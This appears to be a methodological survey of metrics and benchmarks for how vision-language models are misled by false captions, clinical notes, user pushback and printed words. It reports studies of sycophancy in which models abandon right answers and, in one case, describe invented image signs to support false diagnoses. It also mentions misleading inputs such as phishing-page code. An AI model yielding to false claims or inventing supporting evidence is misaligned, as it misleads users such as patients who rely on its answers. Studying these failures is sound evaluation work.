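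The gap between the flip rate and the net loss of accuracy depends mostly on clean accuracy. At 90% clean accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 11 percentage points, because few wrong answers remain to correct. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on videos with true or false captions. Average accuracy was 90.1% without a caption and 51.9% with a false one, a net loss of 42% of the original accuracy. The models flipped 43.4% of their right answers, so for these models the flip rate adds almost nothing to the two accuracy scores.

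The result is very different when models are weak. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose among twelve findings for each of 240 chest X-rays, with and without a clinical indication, the short note saying why a doctor ordered the image. A misleading indication lowered average accuracy from 23.7% to 18.2%, a drop of 5.5 points, or 23% of the original accuracy, yet 45.6% of right answers flipped. The models lost right answers worth roughly 11 points of accuracy and gained new ones worth roughly 5.

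With the true indication, average accuracy rose to 29.9%, but 31.3% of the originally right answers flipped. A flip therefore does not prove that anything misled the model. Some true indications may not have pointed clearly to the finding, since Lee and colleagues took most of them unchanged from hospital records. Even so, the fact that so many answers flipped while accuracy rose suggests that many of the original right answers were unstable to begin with.

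### What a guesser scores

A model that cannot see the X-ray and picks one of the twelve findings at random is right 8.3% of the time. When it is asked again with misleading text, it picks at random again, so 91.7% of its right answers turn wrong even though the text has no influence on it. A model that always chooses the third option is right just as often if the right answers are spread evenly over the options, but it never flips. A ranking by flip rate would put it first, ahead of models that look at the image and sometimes flip. Retention gives both models the same score, but that score is 100%.

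Real models fall somewhere between knowing and guessing. Suppose that a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest afresh each time among k options. Its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/k. Lucky guesses make up (1 − s)/k of all questions, and a fresh guess turns a fraction (k − 1)/k of them wrong. Dividing these losses by a, and expressing s through a, gives the flip rate expected from chance alone:

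b = (1 − a) / (k × a).

With four options, b is about 3% for a model with 90% accuracy and 11% for one with 70%. Averaged over the ten chest X-ray models, the formula gives 37%, compared with observed rates of 45.6% for misleading indications and 31.3% for true ones. Much of the 37% comes from two models that score at about chance level, and without them the average is 24%. The formula is crude, because a model may repeat the same guess when it sees the same image, and a misleading note can influence guesses as well as knowledge. But it shows that chance could explain a large part of the headline figure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that counting only initially right answers does not exclude lucky ones.

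A direct remedy is to measure the chance flips. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replays a text conversation in which a model has already answered, once with a line of pushback from the user and once without it but otherwise identical. It then subtracts the flip rate without pushback from the flip rate with it. Without any pushback, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems, and an ordinary flip rate would have attributed all of these changes to pushback. Models generally changed their answers no more often than independent draws would predict, and often much less, because seeing their earlier answer made them more likely to repeat it. The formula for b is therefore likely to overstate chance flips in conversations.

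Deleting the text is an incomplete control, since adding any text may change an answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested two medical vision-language models by altering one clinical detail in a model's own written reasoning and returning it to the model as evidence. Returning the reasoning unaltered, as a control, changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's. Rewording the reasoning without changing its facts then changed only 1.7% and 2.8%. Bhowal and colleagues therefore count flips from the answers given with unaltered reasoning, not from those given with the image alone.

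For captions and notes, irrelevant text of similar length serves the same purpose, but only if researchers count how many individual answers it changes. Le and colleagues' unrelated descriptions barely changed accuracy, but accuracy is a net figure, so answers that became wrong may have been offset by others that became right.

Subtraction does not expose the model that always picks the third option, because that model flips in neither condition. Chen and colleagues shuffle the options for every query, which exposes the model because it becomes wrong whenever the right option moves out of third place. A stricter rule includes a question in the denominator only if the model answers it correctly with the options in two different orders. A model guessing at random among twelve options would do so on 0.7% of questions. For the four-option model with 70% accuracy, the rule would cut the flips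 expected from chance from 11% to 3%. However, it leaves fewer questions, and the harder ones are more likely to be missing.

### Yielding and instability

A model may barely prefer its right answer to the alternatives, even when that answer is not a lucky guess. Several studies from 2026 try to distinguish cases where the model abandons such an answer from cases where it abandons one it would otherwise give every time. Most of these studies test language models without images.

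Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each multiple-choice question to seven models 50 or 100 times before applying any pressure. If p(x) is the share of replies that chose option x, the uncertainty of the model is the entropy

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is zero when all replies agree. They then suggested a new wrong option and recorded whether the model switched. On questions with H = 0, the models switched 10–29% of the time on average, depending on the subject. On the others they switched 30–40% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7% to 77% on economics questions.

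This supports the view that instability makes models easier to sway, but instability does not fully explain sycophancy. Leaving out all uncertain questions lowered the average switch rate by only two to three points per subject, because the models were certain about most questions and still switched their answers on many of them. Huang and Zhang found much the same. A user's contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own replies were divided, but for the most easily swayed models, about half of the total effect still came from questions they had answered consistently.

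*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats this relation as a threshold, where an answer flips when the push from the suggestion is at least as large as the answer's initial lead over the suggested one. A model with a low flip rate may resist suggestions well, or it may have started with larger leads. To tell these apart, the study sorts the questions into five groups by lead and compares flip rates within each group.

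Random instability should also turn some wrong answers right. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any argument or alternative answer turned right answers wrong, but neither the challenges nor simply repeating the question turned wrong ones right. That asymmetry is hard to explain by fresh guessing alone. The effect of such empty challenges varies greatly between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), they flipped 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's eligible answers, more than the 32.8% that flipped when the user stated a wrong opinion. They flipped 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's eligible answers.

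A flip rate also misses the useful effects of a challenge. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that pushback often led Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. The share of its replies with written working rose from 15% to at least 70% under most of the polite challenges and opinions. Under a fairly confident contrary opinion, it was 51 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without written working and was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. A total count of changed answers would count both behaviours as the same fault, so the flip rate should be reported with the correction rate.

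### Which questions to count

In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven frontier models differed greatly in how often they switched away from right answers, even when their accuracy was similar. How much of such a difference is due to the models themselves depends on which questions are used to calculate the flip rate. Researchers can use the questions each model gets right, as Lee and colleagues did, or only those that every model gets right, as Zhang and colleagues did for ConText-VQA.

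A flip rate calculated over the questions a model normally gets right shows users what share of those answers is at risk. But it compares models on different questions, which can penalise the better one. Suppose a weak model gets 50 easy questions right and flips on 10 of them, a rate of 20%. A stronger model also flips on 10 of those 50, but it gets another 40 hard questions right and flips on 20 of them. Its flip rate is 33%, even though both models flip equally often on the easy questions.

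A shared set removes this problem but creates others. It is limited to questions that the weakest model can answer. Only two of the 920 questions in ConText-VQA ask for counting, a known weakness of these models, though that may reflect the source dataset as much as the selection. Adding one poor model to the comparison can also change every model's score. For the chest X-rays, a shared set would be too small to be useful. It could include at most 20 of the 240 cases, because the weakest model got only 20 right.

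The choice of questions can noticeably change a result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied how often text-only models give in to a user's objection, and whether the position of the formatting instruction in the prompt affects this. Moving the instruction from the objection to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often, by 14.3 percentage points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly and by 19.0 points on the 36 that a second model had also answered correctly. On the other six questions, the move must on average have made Qwen2.5-3B give in less often. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few questions, and Gupta and colleagues use the shared set only to compare the two models.

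Both versions use the same recorded answers, so reporting both takes only a second calculation. Even on a shared set, models may differ in how sure they are of their answers. One model may choose the right option every time and another only slightly more often than a competing option, yet a single trial could include the question for both. Where repeated answers can be collected, comparing models on questions they answer with similar consistency is fairer than using either set alone.

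## Trap-following rates: whether the error matches the misleading text

The invented models A and B have the same flip rate, but all 30 of A's flips match the trap answer and only 5 of B's do. A trap-following rate measures this difference. If a model changes its answer from "flight" to "sitting" after the message about the bird, the message is the likely cause. The message may also have interfered if the answer changes to "nesting", but that answer does not match the message's claim.

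### How strong the evidence is

Suppose a question has k options, and an error unrelated to the text is equally likely to fall on any of the k − 1 wrong ones. Such an error matches the trap with probability 1/(k − 1), while an error caused by the text nearly always matches it. A match is therefore about k − 1 times as likely when the text caused the error as when the model erred at random. This factor is 3 for the bird question, which makes a match weak evidence about any single reply, and 11 for a question with twelve options.

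The evidence gets stronger over many errors. Suppose that a share t of a model's errors come from believing the text and always match the trap, and that the rest fall evenly on the wrong options. The share m of errors that match is then t + (1 − t)/(k − 1), which gives

t = [m(k − 1) − 1] / (k − 2).

If half of a model's errors on four-option questions match the trap, t is only 25%. The other matches are what luck would produce.

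A match with the misleading text can be much stronger evidence when answers are free-form. In their phishing test, Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name, such as MobrisPremier, into a web page's code. A model is very unlikely to produce that name without having read it there, so a single such answer nearly proves that the model followed the code. But an invented name is also easier to reject. When the code and the screenshot led to different answers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the code less than 1% of the time. With false descriptions of everyday photographs, they followed the text 27% and 10% of the time, respectively. The phishing prompt also warned of attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a more plausible trap catches more models but also matches more errors that would have happened anyway.

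### Three denominators

Researchers divide the number of trap answers by at least three different totals. For the invented models the results are:

| Measure | Denominator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap-following rate | All answers | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| Text preference ratio (simplified) | Answers that match either the text or the image | 44% | 17% | 46% |
| Context-aligned error rate | Flips from right to wrong | 100% | 17% | 89% |

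All three measures separate B from the others, but they answer different questions.

The trap-following rate over all answers measures how often the writer of a false caption gets the intended result, which is what matters for phishing. It includes trap answers to questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, which make up 10 of A's 40 trap answers. The resistance score in V-FAT is one minus this rate.

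The context-aligned error rate, which Lee and colleagues introduced with their chest X-ray benchmark, leaves those questions out. It describes only the answers that flipped, without showing how many did. C scores lower than A on it, although the text moved 40 of C's right answers to the trap and only 30 of A's. A model that flipped once in a thousand questions would score 100% if that flip was to the trap, and a model that never flipped would have no score. Multiplying the rate by the flip rate solves this, because the product is the share of right answers that turned into the trap, which is 37.5% for A, 6% for B and 50% for C.

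The text preference ratio in the table is a simplification that treats the right answer as the image's answer. Deng and colleagues ask each question three times: with the image alone, with the text alone, and with both. They keep only the questions on which the first two answers differ, and calculate

text preference ratio = p(text) / [p(text) + p(image)],

where p(text) is the share of these questions on which the answer given with both sources equals the answer from the text alone, and p(image) is the share on which it equals the answer from the image alone. A model that sticks to its own misperception therefore counts as preferring the image. The text answer may also be right despite the false text. Three models that saw only the false descriptions still gave the reference answer to 16–19% of the questions. For C, the full definition would drop the 15 questions that it corrected, since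 the corrected answers match neither source, and its ratio would rise from 46% to between 51% and 55%.

### Text preference in ten models

Deng and colleagues tested ten models on four tasks: everyday photographs (from a dataset called VQAv2), scanned documents, mathematics with figures, and recognising the brand behind a web page. There were 5,500 questions, and each came with three kinds of text. Matching text supported the right answer, corrupted text supported a definite wrong one, and irrelevant text came from unrelated Wikipedia articles. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper on it, for example, the corrupted text mentioned broccoli florets. A sentence in front of the text warned the model that it might contain errors. These are some of the results for everyday photographs, all in percent:

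| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, corrupted text | Text preference, corrupted | Text preference, matching | Text preference, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 49.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 69.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 89.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
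| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-7B have almost the same accuracy with corrupted text, but their text preferences are 52% and 29%, respectively. At first sight, they look like real counterparts of A and B, with GPT-4o mini adopting the false text and Qwen2-VL-7B failing in some other way.

Qwen's results with matching text cast doubt on this. Its accuracy rose by about 7 points when the text was true, so it must have taken the right answer from the text on at least that share of questions. Yet its text preference was only 13%. Both figures can hold only if its image answer and its text answer differ on at least 55% of all questions. That is implausible, because Qwen was right 85.5% of the time from the image, and other models were right 84–90% of the time from the matching text alone. Answers that are right so often could differ in meaning on perhaps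 30% of questions. The likely cause is exact matching, which treats "pepper" and "green pepper" as different answers. Qwen may have worded its text-only answers differently from its other answers, so the comparison missed many cases in which it followed the text. In that case the 29% is too low, and the contrast with GPT-4o mini is partly an artefact.

Across all ten models, text preference adds little to misled accuracy on this task. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with only neighbours swapping places and a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for documents and 0.82 for mathematics. Text preference is more useful where models differ in basic ability. LLaVA-NeXT-34B was worse at recognising brands than the smaller 13B version, with a clean accuracy of 66.3% against 83.0%. It was also less accurate with an invented brand in the page's code (53.5% against 60.0%),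 which makes it look easier to mislead, but its text preference was much lower (23% against 41%). Even here, a reader with both clean and misled accuracy could have learned this from retention, which was 81% for the larger model and 72% for the smaller one.

### Where the ratio comes from

Researchers set two sources of evidence against each other before today's vision-language models existed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked people and image classifiers to name the object in 1,280 images across 16 categories. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22.1% of the time.

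Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, applied the same idea to text. They took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced Germany with Taiwan, and asked a language model whom the country had fought. Their memorization ratio is

M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)],

calculated on questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. The form is the same as that of the text preference ratio, but the desired behaviour is the opposite. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage and regarded "Germany" as the error, because a system that ignores its documents cannot keep up with new facts.

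Later work has found weaknesses in these measures that also apply to the text preference ratio. Dividing by only the matching answers obscures how many there were. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time. The ratio also depends on which answers the researcher allows. On the cat-and-elephant type of image, standard classifiers named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% when they could choose any category they had learned. When Kim and colleagues restricted them to a few categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the matching answers rose from 16% to 40%, though the classifiers had not changed. A multiple-choice question similarly restricts a vision-language model, which may have to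 choose between the trap and the right answer when it would otherwise have said something else.

The ratio also drops some answers that are related to the two sources. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers from their main experiment that were counted as matching neither the original nor the substitute, and found that one in five was one of the two in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". A judge model can reduce this problem and keep more information. The judge in *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of contradictions between images and text, sorts replies into four groups: those that match the image, match the text, point out the conflict, or do none of these.

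Even with perfect matching, the ratio depends on both how much a model favors text and how well it can read each source. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that blurring the image shifts models toward the text's answer, while corrupting the passage shifts them toward the image's. On scanned documents, a mild blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from mostly preferring the image to mostly preferring the text. A high text preference may therefore only mean that the image was hard to read. The memorization ratio has a similar problem. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that this ratio is not very informative for questions whose original answer the model never knew.

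The ratio also doesn't show how much a model depends on a source when nothing contradicts it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of creating a conflict. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they scrambled small parts of the shape. This type of classifier mostly chose the texture in a conflict but depended little on it for ordinary images. A vision-language model might likewise follow false captions often and still get most of its right answers from the picture.

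### Equal flip rates, different errors

The chest X-ray benchmark MC-CXR most clearly shows what matching errors to the trap adds to accuracy and flip rates. For each of 240 X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the right finding, overruling the dataset's own label in 26 cases. The radiologist then chose one wrong finding that was clinically plausible and did not appear alongside the right one in the patient's report. This finding was the trap in every misleading version of the case.

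Three of the misleading versions used text. The radiologist rewrote the clinical indication, the report on an earlier X-ray and a preliminary note so that each pointed to the trap, while details such as location, severity and timing stayed the same. Two versions used images. One added an earlier X-ray from a different patient who had the trap finding, and the other put an arrow on the current X-ray, pointing away from the real abnormality. Each of the five also had a reliable counterpart. Together with the X-ray alone, that makes eleven conditions and 2,522 test items, because the arrows were usable only for some cases. The ten models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaged over the models, the results for misleading context were:

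| Misleading context | Right answers that flipped (%) | Flips that matched the trap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier report | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Preliminary note | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Another patient's X-ray | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Misplaced arrow | 61.7 | 16.5 |

False reports and misplaced arrows overturned almost the same share of right answers, so a hospital that compared only flip rates would consider them equally harmful and miss a difference in the errors they cause. Nearly two thirds of the new answers after a false report matched the finding in the report, while only one in six matched the trap after a misplaced arrow. If flips fell evenly on the eleven wrong findings, 9% would match the trap. Using the formula for t, following the context would explain about 61% of the flips after false reports and 8% of those after misplaced arrows. The two problems call for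 different safeguards, because checking the report against other records could catch many of the errors it causes, but checking the arrow would not predict which wrong finding a model will name.

Across all ten models, 713 of 956 flips matched the trap for text (74.6%), compared with 78 of 443 for images (17.6%). The gap is 57.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 50.9 to 62.8), and it is in the same direction for every model. The preliminary note had the strongest effect, but the gap is still 47.7 points without it. Figures for individual models are much less reliable because they had only 20 to 86 right answers that could flip. For Llama-3.2-11B, 85.7% of the flips after a false indication matched the trap, but this model had only 20 such answers.

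The gap does not prove that models trust text more than images. Lee and colleagues caution that the visual cues may point less clearly to the trap, since nobody tested whether the trap was recognisable from them alone. A second radiologist did check the text in 51 of the cases and agreed that every false indication and every false report implied the trap. An arrow marks a place without naming a finding, and a model that looks there will not see the trap, because the patient does not have it.

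The other patient's X-ray shows the trap, but the model may not recognise it. On the benchmark's own X-rays, the models named the right finding only 23.7% of the time on average. A model that relied entirely on the wrong patient's image might therefore name the trap only about a quarter of the time, not far above the 18.0% that Lee and colleagues observed. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by using only shapes and textures that all four of their classifiers had recognised separately. The same precaution here would mean including another patient's X-ray only if the model names the trap when shown that X-ray alone.

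Some independent evidence suggests that images can change a model's answer without steering it toward what they show. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models label 200 sentences, each with a phrase that could be literal or figurative. They told the models to judge the sentence alone, but some sentences came with a picture. Pictures of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and pictures of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the reading shown.

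### Errors that would match anyway

The chance rate of 1/(k − 1) holds only if errors spread evenly over the wrong options, and they often do not. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on which way the symbols on eye charts point. Even without misleading text, a single direction accounted for 53–80% of the errors for each model and reasoning mode. In Grok's fast mode, 73% of the 2,956 errors were "right". If a false caption had claimed that the symbols pointed right, Grok would have seemed to follow it in most of its errors even if it had ignored the caption.

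Wording that states nothing false can have the same effect. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences about photographs, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. A model may answer "volleyball" because the words "playing" and "beach" suggest it. If a researcher added a caption saying that the women were playing volleyball, the same error would count as following the caption.

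Basavaraj and Chandel measured how common such preferences are by swapping which concept appears in the image and which in the document. Each pair of concepts is tested in both arrangements. A model that follows either the text or the image changes its answer after the swap, while a model that prefers one of the concepts gives the same answer both times.

| Model | Follows the text (%) | Follows the image (%) | Prefers one concept (%) |
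|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 56.5 | 15.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.2 | 52.0 | 32.8 |

LLaVA-1.6 preferred one concept in 40.6% of pairs, about as often as it followed the text (40.9%). A test in one direction would count this preference as text-following when the preferred concept is the one given in the text, and as image-following when it is the one shown in the image. Basavaraj and Chandel say such a test would have counted all these preferences as text-following, which overlooks the second case. The two errors would roughly cancel out if traps were chosen at random, but not when researchers choose the most plausible wrong answer as the trap, as Zhang and colleagues did.

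Counting only flips from the right answer to the trap excludes questions on which the model chose the trap before seeing the misleading text. But if the model's right answer is unstable, it may still switch to the trap after any disturbance, including an irrelevant message.

As with flip rates, the remedy is to subtract a control:

excess trap-following = share of trap answers with misleading text − share of trap answers with unrelated text.

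Model A gave 20 wrong answers without the misleading text. If unrelated text has no effect, A would have chosen the trap at most 20% of the time anyway, so its excess trap-following rate is between 20 and 40 points. Model B's trap-following rate is only 10%, so all of its trap answers could be mistakes it would have made without the misleading text. To settle this, researchers have to record which wrong answers each model gives in the control condition.

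Deng and colleagues' results with irrelevant text suggest how large the correction might be. On everyday photographs, the ten models' text preference with irrelevant text was at most 14%. On mathematics questions it was 38% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, even though a random Wikipedia passage contains nothing that could help or mislead. The model often gave the same answer with and without the figure, which is a sign of guessing. Its text preference of 84% with corrupted text therefore overstates the influence of the false text. Subtracting one ratio from the other would not give the exact influence, because the two ratios cover different sets of questions.

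*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used 348 five-option picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. The researchers told the model that an "esteemed colleague" had taken the patient's history and that the history pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. As a control, they did this for all four wrong options in each quiz, which gave 1,392 responses. The model kept the right answer in 27% of them, chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% and made a different error in about 5%.

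In this rotation, each wrong diagnosis is the trap exactly once, so a model that ignored the colleague would match the trap in a quarter of its errors on average, whichever wrong diagnosis it favoured. The actual share was 93%. In one quiz, which showed a chest X-ray of a man injured in a car accident, GPT-4V Turbo accepted all four false diagnoses in turn and described supporting signs in the image for three of them. The method needs four runs per question instead of one, and it works only when the wrong answers form a short list.

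## Resisting false text without ignoring true text

Suppose a model ignores every caption, note and message and answers from the image alone. False text never changes its answers, so its flip rate and excess trap-following rate are both zero, apart from random variation. A test that contains only false text would rank this model first. But the model would be useless for tasks that depend on information found only in the text, such as a patient's history or where a photograph was taken.

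Discarding text can make a model's description worse even when part of the text is false. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had eight models describe scientific charts and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against an expert's. For 100 of the charts, they rewrote the caption to mix two or three false claims with accurate ones. All eight models scored higher with this caption than with no caption. Gemma-3-27B accepted most of the false claims, but its score still rose from 60.9 to 70.9. The score depends on a checklist and may miss some false claims, so it could understate the harm.

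Attempts to make models less sycophantic can push them towards ignoring text. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a text-only model, to make it disagree with users more often, then tested it on both sides of 25 topics. On topics where the model had agreed with both of two contradictory opinions, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by about a fifth. The model already rejected the false versions of these statements, so the change brought no benefit on these topics, and a test with false statements alone would have missed the harm.

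*Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024), an early study of sycophancy in vision-language models, also measures how often a model accepts true corrections. It gives the model a false opinion when its first answer is right and a true opinion when it is wrong. This correction rate needs the same caution as resistance, because a model that accepts every opinion also scores well on it. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), prompting LLaMA2 to reason step by step led it to accept 75.2% of true corrections, more than any other method, but did little to stop it from accepting false ones. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of medical models, therefore also gives hints that do not state the right answer, which should help a model little if it can only copy.

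A test of false text therefore needs the control with irrelevant text and a matched condition with true text, which shows whether a model can use what it reads. Deng and colleagues' experiments included both.

### Whether the image should have priority

Most of the measures described so far treat the answer that the image supports as correct. This is plainly right for the bird question, because the question is about the photograph and the message is only a claim about it. It is less clear for the picture quizzes in which a colleague reported a false patient history. A white patch on a chest X-ray can be pneumonia or a tumour, and a reliable history of fever or weight loss should change which a doctor considers more likely. Lee and colleagues cite reviews showing that clinical history affects the accuracy of radiologists' reports, and that doctors routinely read X-rays together with it.

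Giving the image fixed priority still has advantages. Each question has one right answer, which researchers can check without first estimating how far to trust the text. An answer taken from a false note always counts as an error. And when an attacker may have written the text, as on a phishing page, a firm rule is harder to exploit than case-by-case judgment.

But the rule can be wrong even for questions about what is visible, for instance when the photograph is badly blurred and the caption is reliable. A user's statement can also be evidence, and *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model may be updating rationally when it changes its answer in response. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore treat giving text too little weight as a failure as serious as giving it too much. Of their four models, InternVL3 followed false documents least often and LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B most often, but by that standard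 the two are about equally far from the ideal observer.

How much weight the text deserves depends on how often it is right. The ten chest X-ray models averaged 23.7% accuracy with the X-ray alone, 66.2% with a true preliminary note and 9.3% with a false one. If a share r of the notes is true, average accuracy with notes is

66.2r + 9.3(1 − r),

which exceeds 23.7% as soon as r is above about 25%. With notes that are right nine times in ten, the models would average about 60%, and ignoring the notes would cost them more than half of their right answers. The calculation favours the notes, because the true ones came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray and more or less contained the answer. Even so, a model that follows notes readily is badly suited to a test in which half of them are false and may be well suited to a hospital.

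A benchmark should therefore specify which source settles a disagreement between image and text. A false patient history is a fair test only when the question is "What does this X-ray show?" If the question is "What is the most likely diagnosis, given everything here?", the model also needs some idea of how reliable the history is. Deng and colleagues warned that the text might contain errors, but a warning like that doesn't specify whether one text in a hundred is wrong or every other one.

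Stating a figure may not be enough either. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave language models a base rate (how common each answer was) and compared the change in their judgments with the change the base rate warranted. Models without post-training adjusted their judgments too little, while the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted theirs too much.

### Reading some words and ignoring others

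Always reading text and always ignoring it both fail in street scenes, since a driver has to read the speed limit but not obey a word on a billboard. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench to test reading and ignoring text on the same photographs. They started from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, and used existing object labels to add a question about which object is present. They then printed a misleading word on copies of each photograph, away from the existing writing so that the right answer stayed legible.

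Each of the 3,166 test photographs appears with an object question and a reading question, both with and without misleading text. In one example, the object question offers the choices traffic sign, fire hydrant, house and boy, and the misleading text is "fire hydrant". The reading question asks what numbers are on the signs. The correct answer is 617 and 619, and the misleading text is "300".

Waseda and colleagues report four-option accuracy for the object questions and use the scoring formula of the original VQA dataset for the reading questions. They also include an open-ended object question, which they score by subtracting the reply's match with the printed word from its match with the right label.

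Waseda and colleagues tested six models as released and after two kinds of extra training on 16,000 examples. The first kind used only object questions with a misleading word, which rewards a model for disregarding writing. The second kind was half object questions and half reading questions. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model and training | Object, no added word | Object, misleading word | Reading, no added word | Reading, misleading word |
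|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as released | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Object questions only | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Both kinds of question | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, as released | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Object questions only | 98.1 | 98.8 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| Both kinds of question | 97.6 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| SmolVLM-2B, as released | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
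| Object questions only | 94.7 | 94.9 | 35.4 | 28.3 |
| Both kinds of question | 96.0 | 93.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 |

A benchmark with only object questions would favour the first kind of training, which gives all three models slightly higher accuracy under attack. However, SmolVLM-2B lost half of its ability to read with this training. The second kind of training scores at most 1.6 points lower on the attacked object questions and preserves most or all of the models' ability to read. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it worked almost as well when Waseda and colleagues adjusted only the language model. Adjusting only the visual encoder brought no improvement, which suggests that whether a model reads or ignores text depends mainly on the language model.

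Training may have taught the models to rule out whatever word is printed, rather than when to read it. In the multiple-choice questions, the printed word is always one of the wrong options. After training on object questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 98.4% of the time without a printed word and 99.7% of the time when the printed word named the most similar wrong option. A model that ignored the writing would have scored the same in both cases.

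RIO-Bench doesn't test for this, for example by printing the words "traffic sign" on a picture of a traffic sign. It also uses the same typeface for all added words, in both training and testing. A model could learn to ignore words in that typeface, which would help explain why, after the second kind of training, two of the three models in the table read slightly better with a misleading word than without one.

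### Declining to answer

When image and text disagree, choosing either one may be wrong. *Mixed Signals* (2025) argues that a model should ideally report the conflict, but many benchmarks don't allow this. Lee and colleagues, for example, offer no option to abstain, and they count any reply without a valid answer letter as wrong.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) makes abstention one of five options. Each of its 255 questions comes with a video, a sound recording and a text passage, which at first present the same thing, such as a barking dog. The model has to recognise it and then recall a fact about it. The researchers made eight versions of each question by replacing none, one, two or all three of the sources with material about something else, chosen separately for each source. They used one set of real and one set of AI-generated recordings, for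 a total of 4,080 items. Human annotators decided whether the evidence in each item supported an answer or the model should abstain.

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier. With the AI-generated set and no step-by-step reasoning, abstention rates for four of them were, in percent:

| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
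| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

All the models abstained more often as the researchers replaced more sources, so they were somewhat sensitive to conflict, but their confidence hardly reflected this. Gemini 2.5's average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 96.9% between the first column and the last. Asking the models to reason step by step brought abstention closer to human rates for eight of the ten, but it made most of them even more confident.

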